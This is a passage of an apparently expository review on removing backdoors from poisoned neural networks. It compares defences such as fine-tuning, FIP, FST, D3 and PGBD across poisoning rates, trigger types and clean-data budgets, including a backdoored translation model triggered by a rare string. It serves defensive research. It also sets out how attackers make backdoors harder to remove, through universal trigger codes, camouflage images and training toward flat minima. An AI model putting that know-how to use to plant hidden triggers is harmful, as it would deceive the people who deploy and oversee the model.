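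1. They passed 25 images of each class through a publicly available classifier and recorded its internal representation of each image.
2. They compressed these representations to the 30 dimensions that best separate the classes.
3. In each dimension, a class received a 1 if its average lay above the average of all the classes, and a 0 if not.
4. They drew the resulting 30-digit code as a grid of black and white squares in the top left corner of the image, covering 3.8% of it.

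Related classes share many of these squares, so an image poisoned for one class also helps the network learn the triggers of other classes. In one test, 100 classes had a single poisoned image each. The ASR on those classes rose from almost zero to over 70% as the attackers added poisoned images to the other 900 classes.

Schneider and colleagues then tried four defences on a ResNet-18, each with 1% of the clean data (about 12,800 images), and stopped any defence that lowered clean accuracy by more than two points. For comparison, they built a simpler attack that gives each class a random patch unrelated to the other classes' patches. The table shows the ASR in per cent before and after each defence.

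| Poisoned images | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (0.16%) | 80.1 | 70.3 | 73.5 | 70.1 | 73.9 |
| 5,000 (0.39%) | 95.5 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| 8,000 (0.62%) | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 95.4 | 95.3 |
| 8,000, random patches | 100 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 98.0 | 99.9 |

None of the defences came close to removing the backdoor. Against the weakest version, with 2,000 poisoned images, fine-tuning needed about 40% of the training set as clean data to remove the backdoor completely within the two-point limit. That is 512,466 images, or 512 per class, and few defenders could check so many by hand. The defences were not run on ImageNet-6K, the largest dataset in the study, so the estimate of 78,000 images to inspect there only gives the size of a 1% budget, not whether 1% would be enough.

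### How far the 40% generalises

Plain fine-tuning needed a large share of the training set on CIFAR-10 as well as on ImageNet. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Xu and colleagues, 20% was too little to remove the backdoor from all ten networks and 100% was enough, a range that includes the 40% needed on ImageNet. The total number of images needed rose from between 10,000 and 50,000 on CIFAR-10 to half a million on ImageNet, but the number per class fell from between 1,000 and 5,000 to 512. The attacks, settings and stopping rules differ too much for this comparison to be precise, but it doesn't support the idea that a larger dataset needs a larger share.

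The two-point limit on accuracy loss probably explains much of the 40% figure. With a small clean set, overfitting lowers accuracy to the limit before the backdoor is gone. A larger set lets the defender train harder before reaching it, and Schneider and colleagues doubled the learning rate, from 0.0005 to 0.001, for the experiment with more clean data. They also found that the ASR fell roughly linearly as they gave up more accuracy. A defender willing to lose four or five points would presumably need less than 40%, though Schneider and colleagues did not measure how much less.

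They took the settings for all four defences from earlier work that had tuned them against BadNets, and these were gentle. The learning rate for fine-tuning was a fortieth of the 0.02 that Xu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Fine-pruning at the original rate of 10% reduced accuracy too much, so they cut it to 0.1% of the last convolutional layer. That layer has 512 channels in a ResNet-18, so 0.1% is less than one channel and, taken literally, the fine-pruning result is another fine-tuning result.

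Neural Cleanse failed because every class had a backdoor and none stood out as the target, a problem that clean data cannot fix.

The backdoor with random patches also survived all four defences, with at least 98% ASR, so shared codes were not what let the backdoor survive. This weakens the objection that the 40% reflects an unusual attack. But the random patches also targeted all 1,000 classes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having many targets from the effect of ImageNet itself. Schneider and colleagues say their result agrees with an earlier study by Lukas and Kerschbaum, which also found that backdoors in ImageNet-1K networks resist these defences. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gentle settings came from that study. All of the tests used one kind of network, a ResNet-18.

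### Removing ImageNet backdoors with 3%

FIP starts from the observation that backdoored networks end training in a sharper minimum than clean ones, meaning that small changes to the weights raise the loss more steeply. Karim and colleagues measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. For a BadNets network trained on CIFAR-10, this was 573.8 before purification and 2.79 afterwards. Computing the Hessian at every step would be too expensive, so FIP uses a cheaper quantity that approximates its trace. The method minimises

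L(θ) + η_F · Tr(F) + (η_r / 2) · Σᵢ F̄ᵢ(θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²

where L is the ordinary classification loss on the clean images and θ the network's weights. F is the Fisher information matrix, whose trace adds up, over all the weights, the average squared slope of the log-probability of the correct label. Lowering it pushes the network towards a flatter region. In the last term, θ̄ᵢ is the original value of weight i, and F̄ᵢ measures how strongly the original network's answers on clean images depend on that weight. Weights that matter for clean images therefore stay close to where they were. Weights that mostly serve the trigger have little effect on clean images, so they can move more freely.

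The added terms have different effects. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the flatness term raised the attack success rate of BadNets from 1.86% to 5.54%. Leaving out the last term instead lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points on average.

FIP also trains fewer parameters, which leaves less room to overfit a small trusted set. It splits each layer's weight matrix into fixed directions and a strength for each direction, then trains only the strengths. In one example layer, this reduces the number of trained values from 819,200 to 256.

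On ImageNet-1K, Karim and colleagues planted eleven backdoors in ResNet-50 networks at a poisoning rate of 5%, then purified the networks with two passes over 3% clean data. The average ASR fell from 97.7% to 2.2%, and accuracy fell by 2.40 points. With NFT and the same 3%, they report that ASR fell by 94.03 points on average and accuracy by 2.84 points.

Two of the eleven attacks target every class by making the model classify images of each class as the next class in the list. FIP reduced their ASR to 2.38% and 3.77%, so a backdoor with many target classes can still be removed with 3% clean data. These attacks give the attacker less control than a universal backdoor, because images of each class can be misclassified as only one other class.

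These results do not contradict the 40%, because the experiments differ in at least four ways:

- **Accuracy limit.** FIP lost more than two points on six of the eleven attacks and NFT on nine. Under the rule in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, a defender would have stopped many of these runs before they finished.
- **Clean data.** Three per cent is about 38,400 images, three times what the four defences received.
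- **Poisoned data.** A rate of 5% on ImageNet-1K is about 64,000 poisoned images, against 2,000 for the universal backdoor.
- **Method.** Neither FIP nor NFT is plain fine-tuning, and neither paper tried its method on a universal backdoor.

FIP's success is probably due to its penalties and its small number of trainable values, not the amount of training. Its two passes over 38,400 images show the network fewer than 80,000 images, while the fine-tuning schedule in *Universal Backdoor Attacks* allowed for 640,000. The choice of method matters even when the data is held fixed. Given the same 3%, ANP reduced accuracy by 5.11 points and left more of the backdoor in place than FIP. FT-SAM removed nearly as much of the backdoor as FIP but reduced accuracy by 4.24 points.

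The FIP and NFT figures may be unreliable. The same group produced both, and the two papers share results that ought to differ. After purification, the ASR and accuracy are identical to two decimal places for three of the eleven attacks on ImageNet-1K and four of the nine on Tiny-ImageNet. Two different methods are unlikely to agree so exactly by chance, so some entries probably appear in both tables by mistake. The NFT paper also gives two poisoning rates for its ImageNet networks, 10% in the main text and 5% in the supplement. The two papers should count as one piece of evidence that 3% can be enough, and a replication by another group would be stronger evidence than either.

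### Transformers, video, point clouds and translation

Most of the networks so far are convolutional, but Karim and colleagues also ran FIP on CIFAR-10 with ViT-S, a small vision transformer that divides an image into patches and relates them through attention. Across four attacks, FIP left ViT-S with an ASR between 1.48% and 3.63% and reduced its accuracy by 1.3 to 1.9 points. Two other convolutional networks, VGG-16 and EfficientNet, lost between 0.5 and 2.3 points. The transformer evidently did not need more clean data than they did. But ViT-S has 21 million weights, only about twice as many as a ResNet-18, so the test is weak evidence about much larger models.

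FIP did less well outside ordinary image classification:

| Task and dataset | Clean data | ASR (%) | Clean performance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising actions in video, UCF-101 | 5% of each class | 81.3 → 12.1 | 75.6 → 72.4 |
| Recognising actions in video, HMDB-51 | 5% of each class | 80.2 → 9.0 | 45.0 → 40.6 |
| Labelling several objects per photograph, MS-COCO | 5,000 images | 85.6 → 15.0 | 88.0 → 85.2 |
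| Classifying 3D point clouds, ModelNet, strongest of four attacks | 400 point clouds | 98.6 → 9.6 | 89.1 → 85.7 |

All four backdoors kept an ASR well above the 5% threshold for removal. Too little clean data could be the cause, since the video datasets have little more than a hundred clips per class and 5% of those is only a handful. The attacks may also be harder to remove. On MS-COCO the trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, such as a car, a person and a truck in the same photograph, which resembles the composite attack that NFT had difficulty removing on CIFAR-10. Karim and colleagues used a single clean-data budget for each task, so their results cannot show which explanation is right. The point-cloud figures are no more independent than the ImageNet ones, since all four rows match those in the NFT paper exactly.

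For their language test, they poisoned 10% of an English–German translation dataset so that a rare string such as "bb" in the input made the model produce an unrelated output. They then fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps, with 10% of the data as the trusted set. They measured the results with BLEU, which scores how closely an output matches a reference text from 0 to 100. On triggered sentences, the match with the attacker's text fell from 99.2 to 3.0, compared with 15.1 for NAD. The score on clean sentences fell only from 27.0 to 26.6. The 10% trusted set was a larger share than in any of the image tests, and they did not try a smaller one. The model was a sequence-to-sequence translator of a type that predates today's large language models, so the 10% figure is a poor guide to how much trusted data those would need.

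The usual ways of stating a clean-data budget start to fail for models that learn from images and captions together, such as CLIP. These models have no fixed list of classes, so a number of images per class has no clear meaning, and a share of the training set quickly becomes impractical. LAION-5B, a public dataset, has more than five billion image–caption pairs, so a 1% budget would mean checking over 50 million. Schneider and colleagues used CLIP to design some of their triggers but did not attack it, and they leave open how well universal backdoors work on large pre-trained models later fine-tuned on poisoned data. Clean fine-tuning damaged Qwen3-VL's ordinary performance, which suggests that keeping such a model useful may be the harder part of removing a backdoor.

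## How do the poisoning rate and the trigger change the need?

The attacker chooses how many training examples to poison and what the trigger looks like, and the defender knows neither. With plain fine-tuning on small image datasets, a lightly poisoned network often needs more clean data than a heavily poisoned one. A trusted set that removes a backdoor planted with 5,000 poisoned images can fail to remove the same backdoor planted with 500.

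### A thousand clean images against five poisoning rates

Min and colleagues tested backdoor removal on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks and a trusted set of 1,000 images (2%). They planted BadNets, Blended and SSBA backdoors at poisoning rates of 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.5%. They also planted the label-consistent attack, but at no more than 10%, because it uses only images of the target class, which make up a tenth of the dataset. They tried vanilla fine-tuning at learning rates from 0.01 to 0.03 and linear probing at rates from 0.3 to 0.7, and focused on settings that kept clean accuracy at about 92%.

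At poisoning rates of 10% and above, both methods removed the backdoors. Linear probing did better than fine-tuning the whole network, bringing the ASR below 5% on every attack and lowering accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At 5% and below, both methods failed against BadNets, Blended and SSBA. They removed the label-consistent backdoor at 5% but not at lower rates. Min and colleagues saw the same pattern on GTSRB and with two larger networks. The table gives the ASR (%) on CIFAR-10 at the two lowest rates.

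| Attack | Poisoning rate | Before | After linear probing | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 100 | 100 | 99.83 |
| BadNets | 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 99.07 |
| Blended | 1% | 98.12 | 98.98 | 82.36 |
| Blended | 0.5% | 92.46 | 93.72 | 75.99 |
| SSBA | 1% | 79.54 | 82.39 | 30.16 |
| SSBA | 0.5% | 50.20 | 51.67 | 12.69 |
| Label-consistent | 1% | 99.16 | 99.98 | 94.83 |
| Label-consistent | 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 99.96 |

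Linear probing did not lower the ASR in any of these eight tests and usually raised it slightly. Fine-tuning did best against SSBA, but at a 0.5% poisoning rate SSBA worked on only half of the triggered images even before fine-tuning.

Having more trusted images than poisoned ones does not guarantee that a defender can remove the backdoor. With a trusted set of about 1,000 images, removal succeeded at a 10% poisoning rate, when the network had trained on about 5,000 poisoned images, but failed at 1%, when it had trained on about 500.

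### Why rare poison is harder to remove

A network such as ResNet-18 has a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer, which weighs those numbers to score each class. Min and colleagues plotted the features of CIFAR-10 test images with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as a flat map with similar items close together. In a network with a Blended backdoor at a 10% poisoning rate, the triggered images formed their own cluster. At 1%, they were mixed in with genuine images of the target class, which Min and colleagues call entanglement.

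Entanglement would explain why linear probing fails. The final layer's only input is the features. If a triggered photograph of a dog has nearly the same features as a genuine photograph from the target class, a final layer that classifies the genuine one correctly will also assign the triggered one to the target class. Separating the two requires changing the feature extractor. Vanilla fine-tuning can change it, but the features had barely moved on the t-SNE map afterwards.

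To test this, Min and colleagues forced the features to change in two ways, both of which began by replacing the final layer with random weights. FE-tuning then froze that layer and trained only the feature extractor, while FT-init trained the whole network. Across the eight tests in the table, the average ASR was 90.91% after linear probing and 74.36% after vanilla fine-tuning. FT-init lowered it to 52.60% and FE-tuning to 15.11%. FE-tuning reduced accuracy more, though, averaging 91.81% against 94.35% for linear probing, because the feature extractor had to fit a fixed, random final layer.

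These experiments support the idea that a defender must change the network more when poison is rare, but they are weaker evidence that entanglement is the reason. A t-SNE map can distort distances, and the published maps of ordinary backdoors cover only the Blended attack. Randomly reinitializing the final layer also changes much more than the overlap between triggered and genuine images.

Another result suggests that the overlap is incomplete. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023) proposes NGF, which, like linear probing, normally trains only the final layer. NGF multiplies each update by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, so that the step accounts for how strongly each weight affects the network's outputs. When Min and colleagues ran NGF against BadNets at a 1% poisoning rate, the ASR fell to 6.69%, while linear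 probing had left it at 100%. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, far less than if the network had stopped recognising the target class altogether. Some final layer could therefore separate most triggered images from genuine ones, but ordinary linear probing did not find it.

### How Feature Shift Tuning moves the features

Min and colleagues designed FST to get the low ASR of FE-tuning without its loss of accuracy. It minimises

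E[L(f(w; φ(θ; x)), y)] + α⟨w, w_ori⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w_ori‖

over θ and w. The first term is the average classification loss on the trusted images x with labels y. The feature extractor φ has weights θ, the final layer f has weights w, and w_ori is the final layer of the backdoored network. The second term is the penalty that turns the new layer away from the old one, and α sets its strength. The procedure runs as follows:

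1. The defender replaces the final layer with random weights and keeps the feature extractor.
2. For each batch of trusted images, the defender computes the classification loss and updates θ to reduce it.
3. The defender updates w to reduce the same loss plus the penalty. The gradient of the penalty is simply α·w_ori, so each update also subtracts a small, fixed multiple of the old layer.
4. The defender rescales w to the length of w_ori and takes the next batch.

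Without the rescaling, w could keep growing in the direction opposite to w_ori. The penalty would then fall without limit and dominate the classification loss.

The penalty acts on the final layer in order to shift the features. Without triggered images, the defender cannot push their features away directly. Min and colleagues use w_ori, the old layer's weights, as a stand-in for those features, because the old layer had adapted to both clean and triggered images. Once the new layer's weights point in a different direction, training on the trusted images changes the features of clean images to match. The trusted set has no triggered images to change their features in the same way, which is probably why they form a separate cluster on the map after FST.

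FT-init is FST with α set to zero. When Min and colleagues raised α from 0 to 0.1 against BadNets and Blended, the ASR quickly fell below 5%. Larger values kept it below 4% and lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points, so a defender can choose α without knowing the attack.

Across 19 tests on CIFAR-10, FST left an average ASR of 0.52% and a maximum of 3.07%, for Blended at a 5% poisoning rate. FST also worked at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, with an ASR of at most 3.33%. VGG19-BN ends in several fully connected layers instead of one, and applying FST only to the last of them failed. When Min and colleagues penalised all of these layers, the average ASR was 6.18%, with large differences between attacks.

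### The rate matters for some attacks and not for others

As a rough rule, lower poisoning rates make backdoors harder to remove with vanilla fine-tuning, but this does not hold for stronger methods. Min and colleagues compared FST with I-BAU and FT+SAM, a simplified version of FT-SAM that they wrote because the original code was not yet public. The table shows the ASR (%) that I-BAU and FT+SAM left on CIFAR-10 with the same 1,000 clean images, and the ASR before any defence at the lowest poisoning rate.

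| Attack | FT+SAM, 5% rate | FT+SAM, 1% | FT+SAM, 0.5% | I-BAU, 5% rate | I-BAU, 1% | I-BAU, 0.5% | No defence, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.99 | 23.72 | 43.04 | 1.84 | 2.93 | 10.01 | 100 |
| SIG | 1.96 | 17.27 | 61.93 | 84.97 | 18.33 | 37.80 | 93.76 |
| Label-consistent | 19.34 | 27.88 | 84.37 | 42.27 | 10.33 | 81.94 | 100 |
| Blended | 40.80 | 14.59 | 29.32 | 43.51 | 24.57 | 15.73 | 92.46 |
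| SSBA | 2.69 | 2.35 | 1.98 | 6.76 | 4.66 | 1.62 | 50.20 |
| WaNet | 1.51 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 0.39 | 1.22 | 16.56 |

Against BadNets, SIG and the label-consistent attack, FT+SAM did worse each time the poisoning rate fell. Against Blended, FT+SAM did worst at the highest rate, and I-BAU did steadily better as the rate fell. SSBA and WaNet appear easy to remove at a 0.5% rate, but WaNet's ASR of 0.67% after purification means little because it was only 16.56% without a defence.

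There are more exceptions on other datasets. On GTSRB, the ASR of BadNets after FT+SAM was below 1% at all three poisoning rates, but that of Blended rose from 41.91% at a 5% rate to 76.35% at 1%. On Tiny-ImageNet, with a pre-trained Swin transformer and 5% clean data, the ASR of BadNets after FT+SAM was 81.93% at a 5% poisoning rate, 98.38% at 1% and 60.50% at 0.5%. In the universal-backdoor tests on ImageNet, removal became harder as the attackers poisoned more data.

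Lowering the poisoning rate probably has two opposing effects. It gives the network less opportunity to learn the backdoor, which should weaken the backdoor. It may also leave triggered images looking more like genuine members of the target class, which protects a backdoor that the network does learn. BadNets still had a 100% ASR at a rate of 0.5%, so the low rate helped the attacker without weakening the attack. With SSBA and WaNet, lower rates mostly weakened the attack.

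### Another explanation: fine-tuning does not go far enough

Wei, Liu and Zha (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, explain the failure of fine-tuning without reference to the poisoning rate. A defender wants weights that give a low loss on clean images and a high loss on triggered images labelled with the target class. Vanilla fine-tuning minimizes only the clean loss. Both losses are already low in the backdoored network, and they are also low for many nearby settings of the weights. Fine-tuning can therefore lower the clean loss a little further and stop while the backdoor still works.

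They tested this on networks with BadNets, WaNet, input-aware and SSBA backdoors. To rule out a shortage of data, they fine-tuned with all the clean samples available to them. They then drew a straight line from the backdoored weights θ_init through the fine-tuned weights θ_ft and measured both losses along it:

θ_t = θ_init + t(θ_ft − θ_init), for t from 0 to 2

Fine-tuning ends at t = 1. For every attack except BadNets, the clean loss fell steadily up to that point while the backdoor loss stayed flat. Beyond t = 1, the backdoor loss rose sharply and the ASR dropped, with little increase in the clean loss, so fine-tuning had been moving in a useful direction but had stopped too early.

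Wei, Liu and Zha also give a mathematical sketch. If the backdoored weights θ_init are a local minimum of the backdoor loss, then moving them a short way, by t·d, raises that loss by about (t²/2)·dᵀHd, where d is θ_ft − θ_init and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss. Doubling the distance then quadruples the rise. The sketch holds only near the starting point, and it does not guarantee that moving further will remove a backdoor, because dᵀHd can be close to zero if the loss is flat in the direction of travel. They present it as an aid to understanding, and the measured curves are better evidence.

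Their method, Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3), makes the distance an explicit goal. It minimises

−d(θ_s, θ_init,s) + λ·max(0, L − ε)

where θ_s is a chosen subset of the weights, normally the final layer, d is its distance from the backdoored version and L is the classification loss on the trusted images. While the loss stays below ε, the method only tries to move further away. Once it exceeds ε, a penalty with strength λ pulls it back. The usual ε of 0.1 corresponds to a confidence of about 90% in the correct class. After each update, the defender rescales θ_s to its original length, because otherwise the method could increase the distance by making all the weights larger without changing the network's decisions.

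D3 and FST do almost the same thing to the final layer. The squared distance between two weight vectors is ‖w‖² + ‖w_ori‖² − 2⟨w, w_ori⟩. Both methods fix the lengths, so increasing the distance, as D3 does, means reducing the inner product, which FST penalises. In the supplement to *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha describe FST as a special case of their framework. One method was motivated by entangled features and the other by the shape of the loss, so we can't tell from their success which explanation is right.

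Linear probing offers a way to tell them apart. Karim and colleagues also tried it, at a 10% poisoning rate with about 500 clean images, but after 100 passes at a learning rate of 0.01, the ASR was still between 93.58% and 98.27% on four attacks. Min and colleagues had succeeded at the same poisoning rate with learning rates 30 to 70 times higher. When Karim and colleagues extended the training to 2,500 passes, the ASR of Blended fell to 7.13%, although BadNets stayed at 82.34%. Separate clusters of features were evidently not enough for linear probing to succeed, and the final layer also had to change a lot.

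If the distance explanation is right, a backdoor planted in a wider flat region should also be harder to remove. Wei, Liu and Zha tested this by training the backdoored networks with sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks such regions, at three strengths. After vanilla fine-tuning, BadNets had an ASR of 26.3% at the lowest strength and 71.24% at the highest. For Blended, the ASR rose from 3.56% to 12.64% after FST and from 0.14% to 2.74% after D3. An attacker who controls training can therefore make removal harder without changing the poisoning rate or the trigger. The gap between D3 and the other methods deserves some caution because Wei, Liu and Zha ran all the competing methods themselves, but every method except D3 did clearly worse against Blended at the highest strength than at the lowest.

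### When would more clean data help?

If entanglement is the obstacle, more clean images barely help linear probing, because linear probing cannot change the features. They help fine-tuning only if training moves the features far enough, and the number of images does not determine whether it does.

If the low-loss region is the obstacle, more clean images of the same kind do little to move the network out of it, because the network already classifies nearly all of them correctly. In the test along the straight line, three of the four backdoors were still active at the end of fine-tuning, even though Wei, Liu and Zha had used all their clean data. The exception was BadNets, which fits the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on the full training set removed a BadNets backdoor from all ten networks. Abundant clean data can be enough to remove a backdoor triggered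 by a simple patch, but it may not be enough for a warp or a sample-specific pattern.

On both accounts, a larger trusted set helps mainly by letting the defender push the weights further before overfitting costs too much accuracy. Wei, Liu and Zha's test of D3 at a 10% poisoning rate shows the effect:

| Trusted images | BadNets: ASR / accuracy (%) | Blended: ASR / accuracy (%) | WaNet: ASR / accuracy (%) |
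|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 2.31 / 88.57 | 2.86 / 90.64 | 1.42 / 91.96 |
| 2,500 (5%) | 0.74 / 90.77 | 0.22 / 92.29 | 0.04 / 93.31 |
| 5,000 (10%) | 0.44 / 90.97 | 0.01 / 92.61 | 0.11 / 93.53 |

With a method that actively pushes the model away from its backdoored state, 500 clean images removed all three backdoors. Adding 2,000 more recovered between 1.35 and 2.2 points of accuracy, and doubling the set to 5,000 added at most another 0.32 points.

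### Triggers compared at the same rate and budget

Wei, Liu and Zha also compare seven triggers under the same conditions. Every network was a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate, and every defence had 2,500 clean images. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Trigger | Before | Fine-tuning | ANP | I-BAU | FT-SAM | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 95.03 | 1.48 | 4.88 | 1.21 | 2.28 | 0.74 |
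| Input-aware (a patch for each image) | 98.26 | 1.72 | 1.32 | 27.08 | 1.54 | 0.06 |
| SIG (wave, clean-label) | 98.27 | 2.37 | 36.42 | 3.68 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| WaNet (warp) | 89.73 | 17.10 | 2.22 | 5.21 | 1.31 | 0.04 |
| SSBA (faint, sample-specific) | 97.86 | 74.79 | 60.17 | 3.97 | 3.20 | 0.81 |
| Low-frequency (smooth pattern) | 99.28 | 78.44 | 39.99 | 44.96 | 6.89 | 1.31 |
| Blended (whole image) | 99.92 | 96.11 | 84.88 | 50.53 | 11.61 | 0.22 |

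With the same number of clean images, vanilla fine-tuning succeeded completely against some triggers and failed completely against others. Blended and the low-frequency pattern, which spread over the whole image, were the hardest to remove. Image-specific triggers were not always hard to remove, since input-aware was among the easiest and SSBA among the hardest. The order also depends on the removal method. SIG was easy for fine-tuning but hard for ANP, and SSBA was hard for ANP but easy for I-BAU. FT-SAM and D3 reduced the differences between triggers, but Blended remained the hardest for FT-SAM.

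SIG is a clean-label attack, so it can only poison images from the target class. At a 10% rate on CIFAR-10, every image of that class carries the wave, and the network has no ordinary examples of the class to learn from. Its clean accuracy was 84.48%, about nine points below the Blended network's, which is roughly the drop that misclassifying one class in ten would cause. The trusted set contains ordinary images of this class, so fine-tuning on them should produce large corrections, and accuracy rose to 90.80%. This probably explains much of why the backdoor was easy to remove. Comparing clean-label attacks with others at the same 10% rate therefore makes the defence look more effective than it is.

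Results for the same seven triggers suggest that removal may depend on how much the network still had to learn. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy on the SIG, WaNet and input-aware networks and left an ASR below 20% on each. It slightly lowered accuracy on the Blended, low-frequency and SSBA networks, and those backdoors survived. This pattern fits the distance explanation, because a network that still makes errors on clean images receives larger corrections and so moves further. BadNets is an exception, since its accuracy fell but fine-tuning still removed the backdoor.

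In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, Amula, Samavedam and colleagues tested several of these triggers on the same type of network at a rate of 1%, for a defender with about 5% clean data. They compared existing methods with their own, PGBD. PGBD averages the activations of each class's clean images to get a prototype, then finds the direction from each prototype to the target class's prototype. Fine-tuning penalises movement along these directions. PGBD needs to know the target class, which the defender infers with Neural Cleanse. The last three rows of the table cover networks that recognise the faces of ten celebrities, tested with semantic triggers, which are real objects that would look natural in a photograph.

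| Trigger | ASR before (%) | Fine-tuning | I-BAU | FT-SAM | PGBD | Accuracy before → after PGBD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.93 | 8.43 | 1.81 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 92.34 → 90.66 |
| WaNet | 97.60 | 18.37 | 1.30 | 0.12 | 2.36 | 89.98 → 88.54 |
| SIG | 89.04 | 83.87 | 18.03 | 37.50 | 0.31 | 92.90 → 87.18 |
| Input-aware | 91.01 | 84.44 | 10.23 | 8.02 | 2.68 | 90.49 → 89.43 |
| Blended | 92.94 | 92.40 | 2.31 | 49.67 | 4.87 | 93.06 → 86.11 |
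| Trojan | 100 | 99.92 | 10.42 | 88.12 | 6.76 | 93.00 → 83.60 |
| Sunglasses | 86.19 | 74.45 | 82.87 | 25.97 | 4.97 | 93.33 → 71.67 |
| Tattoo | 72.10 | 31.85 | 23.64 | 9.23 | 2.40 | 78.40 → 86.53 |
| Face mask | 99.69 | 21.10 | 59.03 | 48.19 | 3.33 | 69.23 → 63.46 |

The two tables suggest that the poisoning rate matters most for triggers that are neither the easiest nor the hardest to remove. Fine-tuning did well against BadNets and fairly well against WaNet at both rates, and failed against Blended at both. Only SIG and input-aware changed, with an ASR after fine-tuning of about 2% at the 10% rate and about 84% at the 1% rate. For SIG, a 1% rate leaves nine-tenths of the target class unaltered, so the network learns the class normally and fine-tuning on trusted images has little left to correct. Fine-tuning raised the input-aware network's accuracy by 2.6 points at the 1% rate without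 removing the backdoor, which weakens the link between removal and learning.

### Triggers that look natural and triggers built to hide

The semantic triggers were difficult for a different reason, because some of them varied in appearance. Amula and colleagues used real photos of celebrities wearing sunglasses of many shapes. They added the masks with several photo filters and the tattoo with only one. I-BAU, which has to work out one pattern that could serve as the trigger, did much worse on the sunglasses and masks than on the tattoo, and so did FT-SAM.

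PGBD brought the ASR of all three below 5%, but removing the sunglasses backdoor lowered accuracy by 21.66 points. Amula and colleagues count this as a success on a measure that averages the relative fall in ASR and the share of accuracy that remains. A defender who needed accurate face recognition would probably disagree. The face networks differ from the CIFAR-10 ones in task, architecture and image size, so the semantic rows do not show that a sunglasses backdoor is harder to remove than a Blended one at an equal rate and budget.

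Other attackers produce entanglement on purpose. The Adaptive-Blend attack poisons only 150 CIFAR-10 images and adds another 150 that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, which discourages the network from treating the trigger as a separate feature. Min and colleagues' results are mixed on whether this attack is harder to remove than ordinary Blended at a 0.5% poisoning rate, as it clearly should be if entanglement decided how hard a backdoor is to remove. With the same 1,000 clean images, FT+SAM left an ASR of 42.25% against Adaptive-Blend and 29.32% against ordinary Blended, and NGF left 28.52% and 10.03%. I-BAU left about the same on both, and ANP did better against the adaptive attack (3.85% against 7.92%). FST left 1.37%.

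Using more of these camouflage images in Adaptive-Patch, a version with patch triggers, made the backdoor harder to remove but also less effective before any defence. After FST, the attack still worked on 0.28% of triggered images when the attacker used 150 camouflage images, and on 5.42% with 450. With 450, it had worked on only 54.23% before any defence, so the attacker had given up almost half of the backdoor's effect to hide it better. FST also reduced accuracy by about three points with 450 camouflage images, compared with about one point with 150.

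The intensity of a trigger also matters. Wei, Liu and Zha gave the superimposed picture in the Blended attack a weight of 0.2, as Min and colleagues did. They say their results for FT-SAM against Blended differ from those in the original FT-SAM work because that work used 0.1, and that the stronger blend makes the attack especially challenging. Two papers that both test Blended on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate can therefore be testing attacks of different strength.

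Fine-tuning results against the Blended attack vary greatly at a 10% poisoning rate, even with the same blend. Wei, Liu and Zha still measured a 96.11% attack success rate after fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images, while Min and colleagues removed the backdoor with 1,000. Karim and colleagues reduced the success rate to 4.77% with only about 500. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.69 points in Wei, Liu and Zha's test and by 6.5 points in Karim and colleagues', so Karim and colleagues trained far more aggressively. This helps explain why the results differ.

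With that aggressive schedule, the trigger mattered much less. Across 13 attacks at a 10% poisoning rate, fine-tuning left an ASR below 10% on all but the composite attack, whose trigger mixes ordinary features and whose ASR stayed at 27.80%. The other triggers therefore differ mostly in how aggressively the defender has to fine-tune and how much accuracy the model loses as a result. The number of clean images determines how much of that loss the defender can avoid.

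### Changing the budget and the rate together

These experiments do not show how many additional clean images make up for a lower poisoning rate, because they change one quantity at a time. Min and colleagues varied the rate with 1,000 clean images, and they give a single overall ASR for their separate test with as few as 50. Wei, Liu and Zha varied the size of the trusted set at a 10% poisoning rate, and the poisoning rate with 2,500 trusted images. In the latter test, D3 kept the ASR of BadNets, Blended and the low-frequency attack at or below 2.10% at every rate from 1% to 50%. The rate therefore made little difference to D3 with 2,500 images, but these results do not show whether that is also true with 50 or 100.

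Combining results from different groups does not fill the gap, because the groups implemented the method differently, and those differences could easily outweigh the effect of 1,500 extra clean images. For sharpness-aware fine-tuning at a 1% poisoning rate, ASR against BadNets is lower in the studies with larger trusted sets. Min and colleagues report 23.72% with 1,000 clean images, while Wei, Liu and Zha's supplement gives 1.57% with 2,500 (a budget of about 5%) and Amula and colleagues measured 1.14% with a similar budget. Against Blended, the pattern reverses, with Min and colleagues getting 14.59% with 1,000 images and Amula and colleagues 49.67% with more.

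## Does a low attack success rate show that enough data was used?

Whether a trusted set is large enough depends on the test the purified network has to pass. Researchers define that test by choosing the highest ASR they will accept, how much clean accuracy they will give up, and whether to measure ASR with the attacker's real trigger.

The table applies two rules to a BadNets backdoor at a 1% poisoning rate. One requires an ASR under 5% and an accuracy loss under two points, and the other is looser. The results come from the work on FST by Min and colleagues, who gave every method 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. The backdoored network had an accuracy of 94.52% and an ASR of 100%.

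| Method | ASR left (%) | Accuracy lost (points) | ASR under 5%, loss under 2 points | ASR under 5%, loss under 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FST | 0.01 | 1.71 | pass | pass |
| ANP | 0.78 | 2.14 | fail | pass |
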